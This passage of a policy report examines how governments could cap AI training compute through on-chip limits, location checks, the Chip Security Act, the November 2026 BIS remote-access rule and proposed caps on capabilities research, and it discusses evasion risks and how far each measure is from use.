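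For a cluster of a million chips, the log would take up about 30 megabytes. That is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange in a typical training job, but large compared with a short message. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate machines could summarise the entries for groups of chips. They also note that because the log travels with data, it may miss work that led to no message, such as failed attempts at generating reasoning examples. Reinforcement learning can involve a great deal of such work.

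A compute cap is hard to enforce when a developer splits up a training job. The developer trains up to the cap, saves the model, and loads the file into a second run as if it were ordinary input. The second run's count starts at zero, so it omits the computation already used. To prevent this, the guarantee processors must treat all outside input as suspect, including genuine training data. Petrie and Aarne propose two ways to clear data for use. An auditor could inspect the data, confirm that people produced it, and register a digital fingerprint of it for the processors to check. Alternatively, the system could accept data only if its fingerprint had been on record for a long time.

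Their example of the second remedy combines a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP with a three-month delay. A developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ FLOP would need ten runs in sequence, which they estimate would take at least 30 months. The nine gaps between runs account for 27 of those months, and the runs themselves take time too. Developers could still split up their training, but they could add no more than about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year to any one model. The remedy would also burden honest developers, who would have to submit new training data to an auditor or register it three months ahead.

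A developer could also split a job into parts that run side by side and exchange results through the outside world. Petrie and Aarne think that a delay of even a few seconds might slow this down meaningfully. That seems right for a conventional run, but a five-second delay would barely slow a method like INTELLECT-1's, which has 38 minutes between exchanges. Their limit on the total amount of unexplained data would be better protection against such methods. The system would log this data so that small quantities could not add up. The limit works well against copied models because they are large. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters, for example, fill about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. It works less well against distillation, because a billion words of text from a stronger model take up only a few gigabytes.

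### How far the mechanisms are from use

Ansari rates each of the 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. He based the ratings on a review of published work, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed, and did not test any hardware. Some mechanisms appear at more than one level because a simple version is ready but a secure one is not.

| Level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | working prototypes or products exist | cloud providers' usage records; recognising AI training where the customer cooperates; rough power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; cutting off cloud customers; export controls; licensing based on developers' reports |
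| Near-term | needs engineering but no basic research | identity checks on cloud customers; chip registers; software location checks; limits on cluster size imposed from outside the chip |
| Requires research and development | plausible, no working prototype | FLOP counting on the chip; flexHEG; off-switches in hardware; licences that hardware enforces |
| Speculative | an idea without a clear way to build it | communication limits inside the chip; requiring several parties to approve a training run cryptographically |

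The mechanisms in the first row rely on records, inspectors, cloud companies or customs officers, and none of them lets an authority change a chip's performance after sale. Every design in which the chip itself enforces a limit is in the lower two rows.

Ansari repeats an earlier estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the full set of on-chip functions, and that it would then take about 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Work begun in April 2026, when he wrote, would therefore have its full effect between late 2031 and spring 2034. Petrie and Aarne reach a similar total of 3.7 to 7.9 years, allowing one to four years for redesign and 2.7 to 3.9 years for a new generation of chips to displace the old one in frontier work. Onni Aarne also worked on the estimate that Ansari repeats, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if the two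 estimates were independent.

Petrie's one-year figure is for firmware licences, which might stop a company that buys stolen chips or skips its paperwork. The longer estimates are for equipment that should withstand an owner with a laboratory and physical possession of the chip, so the figures do not really conflict.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location checking is the mechanism closest to becoming compulsory in the United States, and Ansari rates the software version as near-term. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method, in which a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip returns a signed reply that proves its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between them. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres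 of the server. Ansari cites researchers who estimated that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

Nvidia already has software that can do part of this. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips, and confirmed that the software could show which country the chips were in. At the end of November 2026 it announced that it would require "neocloud" customers (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, which can supply locations for US government audits, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

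The Chip Security Act would legally require checks of some kind. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported. Eastland reports that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final text. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

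The committee's version of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, but it need not be electronic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* explains that the bill leaves the method open, so on-site inspection could be enough, and that companies would have to tell the department if a chip turned up somewhere other than its approved address. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that a dishonest owner would have time to prepare because the text calls for "periodic" audits, not surprise ones.

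The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the required checks were untested and might prove unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could comply, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

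A chip that passes a location check runs at full speed for any purpose, in a cluster of any size. Even a chip that fails would keep working, because the Act would give nobody the power to switch it off. Location checking could become a condition of a ceiling if an authority refused to renew licences for chips in the wrong place. Foster argued for time-limited licences on high-end chips in a 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, and says he will introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to verify an operating licence.

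### The limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already sold chips that slowed themselves down for a particular use. In early 2021, people were buying up video game graphics cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which means performing repetitive calculations in return for new coins. To keep cards available for players, Nvidia gave the RTX 3060, released that February, a limiter that recognised Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half without slowing games. It extended the limiter to other models a few months later.

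Nvidia's mining limiter first failed within weeks, when the company accidentally released a test driver that lifted the restriction on some RTX 3060s. Outside programmers recovered part of the lost speed on other cards during 2021. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the limited models, about 15 months after the first of them went on sale. Ethereum abandoned mining that September, which removed the reason for the limiter.

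Petrie argues that an offline licence would be easier to build because it would not have to recognise what kind of work the chip was doing. Disguising a workload would not help against a meter that counts every cycle. A FLOP cap that applied only to training would lose some of that advantage. The accidental release is a more awkward precedent. Petrie warns that if a manufacturer signs one faulty version of its firmware, owners can keep using it indefinitely on any chip they have not updated since. The limiter failed in this way without anyone stealing a key or opening a chip.

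Miners owned their cards and had a strong financial motive to get around the limit, and the same would be true of an AI company under a tight ceiling. But relatively few organisations own AI chips in large numbers, and an authority can inspect and penalise them. Nvidia had no such power over people with a graphics card at home.

Researchers have repeatedly published attacks, some of them physical, that defeated the secure enclaves in commercial processors. Ansari therefore argues that the hardware can be breakable, as long as breaking it would cost companies and criminal groups more than complying, and tampering by states would leave traces that an inspector can find. Petrie likewise expects attacks that need delicate work on each chip to be hard to repeat on thousands of them.

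If chips have to be broken into one at a time, the protection this gives depends on how high the ceiling is. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year takes about 80,000 H100s working at 40% of their rated speed, and breaking into that many is hardly plausible. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, takes only about 80 H100s under the same assumptions, so breaking into enough of them is much more plausible.

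### Objections and the designers' replies

If chips need a licence to keep running, whoever can withhold it can shut down data centres in another country. Most of the firms that design advanced AI chips are American, so Ansari expects importing states to resist a remote off-switch because it would give the United States leverage over them. For this political reason, he rates the off-switch as speculative even if engineers can build it. A government could also use it against domestic companies or researchers it disliked.

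The designers respond mainly by dividing the power. Petrie suggests that each licence could require signatures from several regulators. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of flexHEG, proposes requiring a quorum to approve new rules and letting every chip return permanently to a basic rule set, such as a limit on cluster size alone. An owner who rejected later rules could then keep working on a small scale. This would make the off-switch far less dangerous, but it offers little to a country that depends on large clusters. A quorum also protects a state only if its members don't all come from one alliance. The 2025 report acknowledges that early versions probably couldn't restrict the content of future updates, so buyers would have no technical guarantee against a later rule that made chips report on their owners. Partly for that reason, it favours verification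 without forced updates.

Buyers may also refuse chips they suspect of spying. Nellis and Martina report in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* that, after American politicians called for location checks, China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether its products contained backdoors, which Nvidia denied. flexHEG's designers promise a fully open design that outsiders can audit, and chips that send nothing out unless the owner has reviewed it. Owners could compile the firmware themselves from published code and run the chips with no outside connection. Firmware on an existing Nvidia chip could offer much less reassurance, because the rest of the chip's design is secret. Buyers with an alternative, such as Chinese companies that can use domestic processors, need not accept any of these assurances.

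Millions of chips already in use have no such function. The designers expect newer chips to outnumber them soon. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this will take 2.7 to 3.9 years if the stock of computing power keeps growing as fast as it has, and they note that slower growth would keep old chips useful for longer. They also suggest fitting existing machines with a guarantee processor, perhaps by replacing the network card through which each chip's data passes, though an owner could detach an added part more easily than one built into the chip.

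Petrie's firmware could be added to chips already sold, but only if their owners installed it. He proposes that the law require the update where it can. Elsewhere, he proposes that owners who refuse lose their warranty or their favourable treatment in future export applications. These penalties would not work on people with smuggled chips, who have no warranty or favourable treatment to lose.

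## Limits written into export licences and cloud contracts

Until chips can enforce a compute ceiling themselves, an authority that wants to limit what happens after a sale has to rely on promises. The promise may be a condition of an export licence, a certificate that the buyer signs, or a term in a cloud contract, under which a customer rents computing power on another company's machines. The signatory agrees to stay below a set amount of compute or to keep certain users out, and to report enough for the other side to check. If the signatory breaks the promise, the chips keep working, but it loses something it still wants, such as the licence, the next shipment of chips or, for a cloud customer, the service.

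How well this deters violations depends on the signatory's plans. A data-centre company that buys new chips every year would suffer badly from a ban on shipments, while one that already has all the chips it wants could ignore the ban for as long as those chips last. Cloud customers are easier to control, because the provider still holds the hardware. In early November 2026 the American company Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

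Until that month, the United States controlled the sale of chips to Chinese companies much more tightly than their rental. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them abroad, so developers built data centres in South-East Asia to serve them, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips.

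### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) limits this kind of rental. Although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing it. (Both texts call AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order, but they mean ordinary AI chips.)

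The rule's text ties its effective date to publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that it was published there on 19 November. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* instead reported that the rule took effect immediately, on Monday 16 November. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

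The central requirement applies to anyone supplying advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre outside the United States. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies headquartered in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. As under the 2023 rules, a company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered there.

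BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centres", so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing capacity between buildings. Sites are linked if they share work as a single pool, even if their only connection is digital.

The duty continues after delivery. If an operator bought its chips for permitted customers and later rents too many of them to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers must warn recipients about this rule when they deliver the chips.

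Operators that exceeded the threshold before publication must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS decides each application case by case. An operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow.

An exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose which products or posts to show. The system may only rank, filter or suggest, and someone must file a report with BIS. Software that generates new content does not qualify.

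BIS also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever their use, because it considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if their suppliers report each month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each monthly report includes the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

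*Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026), a law firm's account of the rule, includes the United Arab Emirates among the countries that need a licence, with an exemption for dealings that involve only pre-approved organisations. The rule's own summary names only the other five countries. The United States had moved the Emirates into a group of trusted export destinations in July 2026 (Ata, 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*). If Holland & Knight is right, that move did not end the conditions on AI chips, and an Emirati data centre's access to the chips still depends on which organisations Washington has approved.

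BIS says it will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it could respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export-control system.

### How many chips the threshold allows

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold converts as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Newer chips have higher ratings, and fewer of them reach the threshold. National Law Review gives these approximate figures for other hardware:

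| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a small amount of capacity by industry standards. If 760 H100s worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's chips did, they would need about five months to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training. At 40% of their rated speed, they would need more than fifty years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

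However, the threshold limits only computing speed at one place, not how long the chips can be used. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes the count as the total access that all covered companies receive at one data centre or group of linked ones. On that reading, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, and each would stay below the threshold if it had no other such customers. Using all 7,000 for a single training run would require connecting them, which might make the sites count as linked data centres. Running separate experiments or serving a finished model to customers would not require connecting them.

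The rule's wording does not cover data centres inside the United States because, as National Law Review explains, chips installed there have not left the country. ChinaTalk points out that a Chinese firm renting data-centre capacity in Virginia would therefore need no licence, though it expects BIS to clarify this.

### What customer checks add

When a limit depends on the customer's identity, cloud companies and chip sellers run know-your-customer checks to establish who the customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the capacity. The November rule requires the data centre to check its customers, and the chip seller to obtain the results and be able to show them to BIS.

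The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in the listed countries. BIS's reason, quoted in National Law Review, is to prevent companies from escaping the rules through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Holland & Knight reads the requirement as wider than the usual search for an ultimate parent, because one company can control another without owning most of it.

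BIS also counts access that reaches a Chinese company through an intermediary. Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents 2,000 H100s to a Singapore start-up with no Chinese owners, and the start-up uses them to train a model for a company in Shenzhen. The rule treats the rental as computing power provided for the Shenzhen company. It does the same when an intermediary supplies models to a Chinese company, so it covers some deployment as well as training.

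Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. If a data centre cannot or will not answer the seller's questions, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. BIS can therefore act against the seller without proving what happened inside a foreign data centre. The presumption also gives data centres a commercial reason to question their customers, since a cautious seller will not supply an operator that keeps its customer list secret.

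Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told the Hindustan Times that compliance could be as simple as collecting basic customer information, which companies should largely have already, but Holland & Knight expects a significant new burden across the whole supply chain. Fedasiuk is probably right about a data centre with a dozen large tenants. An operator that rents to resellers has a harder task, because it must find out about companies it has no contract with.

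### What a cloud provider can measure

A cloud provider's billing records show how many chips each customer rented and for how long, so the provider can calculate the most arithmetic the customer could have performed. At its full rated speed, one H100 performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour in 16-bit arithmetic. A customer that has rented fewer than 280,000 H100-hours cannot have reached 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, and one that has rented fewer than 2.8 million cannot have reached 10²⁵. With 8-bit arithmetic, half as many hours would be enough. Real training runs well below the rated speed, so a contract that capped chip-hours at these levels would leave a safety margin, and nobody would have to inspect the customer's code.

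The provider can also monitor electricity use and network traffic, and it can cut off the customer's access, but its records cover only its own machines. A customer with accounts at five providers could stay below a cap with each while exceeding it in total, and only a body that received records from all five could calculate that total. That body would also need the ownership checks, or it might count five subsidiaries of one company as separate customers.

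Chip-hours also don't show what the customer used the chips for, which matters because the recommender exemption depends on purpose and has no limit on quantity. Chris McGuire warned on ChinaTalk's podcast that a broad reading of the exemption would make it a huge loophole. DayOne runs the two largest data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state where most of the known rental to Chinese companies takes place, and gets 69% of its revenue from one company with "a leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk believes this is ByteDance, which owns TikTok. ByteDance has an obvious use for recommender systems but also develops large language models, and an invoice for chip-hours would look the same for either.

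### Allowances that grow with assurances

The November rule sets one threshold for everyone it covers. An earlier American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, gave larger allowances to countries and companies that accepted more conditions. The bureau published this "AI Diffusion Rule" in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, and the November rule formally repealed it.

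The Diffusion Rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 allies and partners, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, could obtain chips almost freely. Macau and the countries under arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Every other country had an allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A government could double its country's allocation by giving the United States certain assurances.

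Data-centre operators could also apply for approved status. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), an approved operator from a middle-group country could obtain more than six times the amount allocated to its entire country. In return, it had to avoid certain business with embargoed countries and show that it could detect prohibited uses. Operators from the United States and its close partners could apply for a worldwide approval. Its main condition, described in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), was that operators keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and partner countries. They could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group.

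Small buyers needed no licence for up to 26.9 million TPP a year. They still had to sign a certificate and notify BIS when they reached that limit, and any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, required advance notice, according to the legal publisher JD Supra.

| Allowance | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, small buyer, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
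| Diffusion Rule, middle-group country | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Diffusion Rule, approved operator from such a country | more than 4.7 billion | more than 300,000 |
| November 2026 rule, access for covered companies at a data centre or linked group | 12 million | 760 |

The last row differs from the others because the November rule limits how much of a data centre's capacity certain foreign companies can use, whereas the Diffusion Rule limited how many chips a country could import. A Malaysian data centre may now hold any number of chips for Malaysian or European customers if BIS licenses the shipments.

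National allocations would have severely restricted South-East Asia. ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100-equivalents added between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, where the tenants are probably Chinese. That is seven times the two countries' combined basic allocations, though approved operators' chips would not have counted towards those limits.

Hughes Hubbard & Reed warned of another drawback of an allocation shared by a country: importers without approved status would race for the quota, so a careful company could find that its competitors had already used it up. The two routes to a larger allowance avoided this by tying the allowance to the conduct of a particular government or operator. Because BIS never enforced the rule, nobody learned whether governments and operators would have kept those assurances.

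A later draft, which the US government withdrew in March 2026, would have set conditions according to cluster size. Buyers of small numbers of chips would have had to accept software that stopped them from linking the chips into larger clusters. Without such a restriction, several buyers could use an exemption for small orders and pool their chips. Twenty buyers with 1,700 H100s each would hold 34,000, enough for a very large training run if they could connect them. The software would do roughly the same job as the fixed groups of chips that researchers have proposed building into hardware, but an owner can usually tamper with software more easily.

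### Whether BIS may license remote computing

BIS's powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control goods, software and technology that leave the country. When a company in Malaysia lets a customer in Beijing log in to its machines, the chips stay in Malaysia. BIS once held that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It gave this advice in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Fedasiuk says the Commerce Department had considered controlling computing power as early as the mid-2000s, until its lawyers concluded that it lacked the authority.

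Congress has considered supplying that authority. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud access, but the bill has not become law. WilmerHale notes that BIS itself had argued for the bill, apparently because it assumed it needed a change in the statute. That will be awkward for the government if an operator challenges the rule in court.

BIS says that the rule controls the chips, and that renting them out is one of the uses it may forbid. Export law has long allowed BIS to require a licence based on how a buyer will use a product, such as to build missiles. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) nevertheless describes the rule as extending the export control system to licences "based on services provided through the use of items".

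The argument seems strongest for new shipments, where a chip crosses a border and BIS attaches a condition to it. It is weaker for an operator that received its chips lawfully and later takes on a Chinese customer, because BIS has to call that change a transfer even though the chips' location and owner stay the same. The 90-day requirement is more doubtful still because, as WilmerHale observes, BIS does not identify which prohibition the new licence would lift. Even if a court struck down these two parts, BIS could still refuse future shipments to those operators, and most of them will want newer chips.

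BIS's 2023 rules required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and lawyers commonly took this to mean the company that received the chips. BIS now says the phrase always included a Chinese company that bought the chips through others, or that remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. If a data centre of any size filled 60% of its capacity with one Chinese tenant in 2024, its supplier may therefore have been involved in a violation. BIS advises companies in this position to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable", and National Law Review describes them as a surprise to much of the industry, which had relied on the older advice.

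### Dependence on enforcement

Fedasiuk supports the rule but says that "it is all going to come down to enforcement", and ChinaTalk agrees. BIS expects about a hundred additional licence applications a year and has not published any factors for deciding those for data centres. Officials could approve or refuse nearly all of them without changing the rule.

US export licensing has recently been strict with Chinese buyers, at least on paper. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned every application without acting on it, according to a House of Representatives disclosure reported by ChinaTalk. Enforcement against diversion has been slower. In 2024 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China unlawfully. In November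 2026 the Treasury Secretary publicly complained that Commerce had been late to restrict the company's supplies. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have delayed to protect relations with China.

ChinaTalk also doubts that the political will behind the rule has lasted. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive shortly before BIS issued the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. According to ChinaTalk, Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him about a week after the rule was issued.

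The rule could affect a lot of computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that remote access supplies about a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of what Chinese companies can use to train their most advanced models, equivalent to some 1.2 million H100s. These figures are rough: ChinaTalk calls them illustrative, and in April it had put the overall share at more than a third. In its model, each additional tenth of the rented compute that the rule actually blocks would delay the growth of China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

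BIS can police this more easily because about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor. A few inspectors could count the chips there and compare them with the customer lists. But Epoch's data cannot include sites that nobody has noticed, and a tighter rule gives operators more reason to hide sites.

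## Limits on the share of compute a company spends on more capable models

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that the leading AI companies publish how they use their compute, and then keep the share used to build more capable models below a fixed percentage. The companies would report this themselves because a cloud provider's invoice shows how many chip-hours a customer used, but only the customer knows what the chips were doing. The proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts of AI development. It is part of a wider debate about "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the arrival of more capable AI without necessarily stopping work on it.

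A company under such a limit would have to give up some of its capabilities research, meaning the experiments, data generation and training that produce more capable models. It could still own any number of chips, train models of any size and serve as many customers as it liked.

### Sorting compute by purpose

The company would first log every job that runs on its AI chips, commonly called GPUs (graphics processing units), and measure it in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). Each entry would include the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the company would also record the code and datasets. For a model that answers questions, it would record which model ran, how many tokens it processed and, if the customer's contract lets the company keep the text, the transcript. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) starts a training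 experiment, the entries for the agent and the experiment would refer to each other.

The company's staff, with help from AI software, then sort the jobs into four categories: capabilities research, serving customers, research that does little for capability, and "safeguard classifiers" (programs that watch for misuse). The company also estimates its idle compute, such as spare machines and new racks not yet in use.

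Finally, the company would publish the split in a report, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify it. The report would explain the method, estimate the error rate, and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of projects that the company says are not capabilities research. Dean and Larsen suggest about 30 projects, drawn in proportion to the compute they used.

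A sample of that size would be a good check on large errors. If 10% of the compute in the sampled category really went to capabilities research, 30 independent draws would have a 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, chance of hitting it at least once. If the share were 2%, the chance would be 45% for one report but 97% over six. The check works only if someone can recognise a mislabelled project from its description, and it does not cover compute that was never logged.

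Dean and Larsen would first put the reports in the safety frameworks that developers publish under California's SB 53. They want to move the reports soon to documents in which a false statement carries real liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect this to prompt a lot of internal checking, because a chief executive and board will want to be sure that they are not publishing something untrue.

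### The example split and the 15% cap

The proposal includes an example disclosure, and Larsen and Dean (2026) set a slowed-down version beside it in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Both are illustrations, not measurements of any company.

| Use of compute | Without a limit | With compute moved away from capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
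| Serving customers, where the results later feed into training | 2% | 1% (by subtraction) |
| Serving customers, all other use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Including customer use that feeds into training, the share of compute spent on capabilities would fall from 66% to 20%. Of those 46 percentage points, 32 would go to serving customers, 7 to safeguards and 7 to other research. The company would therefore recover some of the cost by selling more of its existing service.

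The authors' main estimate uses a tighter cap than the second column, 15% from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by a year. Under the 15% cap, the company in the example would have to cut its compute for capabilities research to less than a quarter of its former level. If it then acquired 4.4 times as many chips, it could do as much capabilities research as before. The Effective Altruism Forum post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* instead recommends a hard cap on the total compute that a company puts into research and development (R&D), which new chips would not loosen.

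Three months earlier, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had suggested minimum shares, for example 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research done in public. These would leave at most 5% for everything else. In the November example, idle machines alone take up 7%, so a company could not meet both minimums unless the rule excluded idle capacity. A single cap on capabilities research avoids this problem and lets the company choose how to use the rest.

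That freedom matters if the aim is more safety research. In the example, customers gain more than four times as much compute as safety and other non-capabilities research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to compare taking extra compute for safety from customers with taking it from capabilities research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety work more time before each new capability arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to the risks at each capability level and delays the better services that customers would eventually get. In the model, the regulator should take the compute from customers alone if those services are worth more than a certain amount, and otherwise from both.

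The model gives some evidence that a cap is unnecessary. If development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a rule that takes safety compute only from customers, mostly early on, reduces the chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, the same rule reduces it to 14%. In both cases, the best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research came within one percentage point of these results. However, the regulator in the model can delay each capability only up to a deadline, which limits what cutting research can achieve. The percentages also depend on assumptions about how much danger each hour of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. Dean and Larsen also want the year-long delay to allow time to put a more durable policy in place.

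### Four difficulties in the count

Large AI companies use several kinds of chip and have to convert them all to one unit, such as H100-equivalents, before they can calculate shares of compute. The right conversion depends on the work. An H20 has 15% of an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic but 119% of its memory bandwidth. Suppose a company ran its research on 100,000 H100s and served customers from 100,000 H20s. Research would take 87% of its compute if the chips were converted by arithmetic speed, but 46% if they were converted by memory bandwidth. These two chips are an extreme pair, but the choice of ratio could decide whether an honest company complied with a cap. Dean and Larsen would therefore have each report state its conversion ratios, and a legal cap would need the same ratios for every company.

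Research that serves both safety and capability is harder to deal with, because a better unit won't settle how to classify it. Training models on human ratings of their answers, for example, makes them less likely to give harmful replies and also makes them more useful. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capability as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety. They concede that a precise definition is hard to give, but argue that the exact line matters little as long as a company can't get large gains in capability from compute that isn't counted as capabilities research. This strict rule makes evasion harder, but useful safety research of this kind must then compete with ordinary model development for the same 15%.

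Lifland and colleagues tried to avoid having to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. Under their plan, the company would publish all the code and results from its safety compute, with limited exceptions. It could use that compute for anything, but its rivals could also use any resulting advance in capability. An auditor would therefore have to judge researchers' intentions less often. Some safety work, such as testing whether a model can help make a weapon, is poorly suited to publication and would presumably need an exception.

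A company's own use of its models is also hard to classify. In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate a model's practice attempts do much the same arithmetic as chips that answer customers, and the same internal coding agent may fix a billing page and write training software. The proposal counts internal use as capabilities research when it serves that research, so the log links each agent to the jobs it starts. Without those links, a cap could miss the growing share of research that AI systems do themselves. Some customers also have "zero data retention" contracts, under which the AI company does not keep their text, so an auditor cannot read the transcripts to check that the use was what the company claims.

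A developer's database covers only the compute that the developer records. An auditor could compare the database with invoices from any cloud providers the developer uses, but the developer may also buy data or research from firms that use their own chips. Dean and Larsen consider outside compute and the misclassification of capabilities research among the most worrying problems, because both can distort a report without anyone explicitly lying. They would have every report state plainly that the company is not relying on either.

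### The error that would remain

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version, with a log, a classification, a published report and an auditor, would be robust enough to verify a slowdown. A binding cap would be a heavy burden on a developer, which would give it a strong incentive to evade the cap. They believe additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even with that incentive.

The effect of a 6% error depends on what the percentage refers to. If it means six percentage points of the company's total compute, a developer that reported 15% might be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be at most about 16%. Either share is far below the 66% in the example, so the cap would still take away most of the company's research compute. However, the error estimate comes from the scheme's designers, and auditors have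 not yet tried the proposed system. Larsen and Dean say they published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and are not very confident in any given detail.

### Capability thresholds

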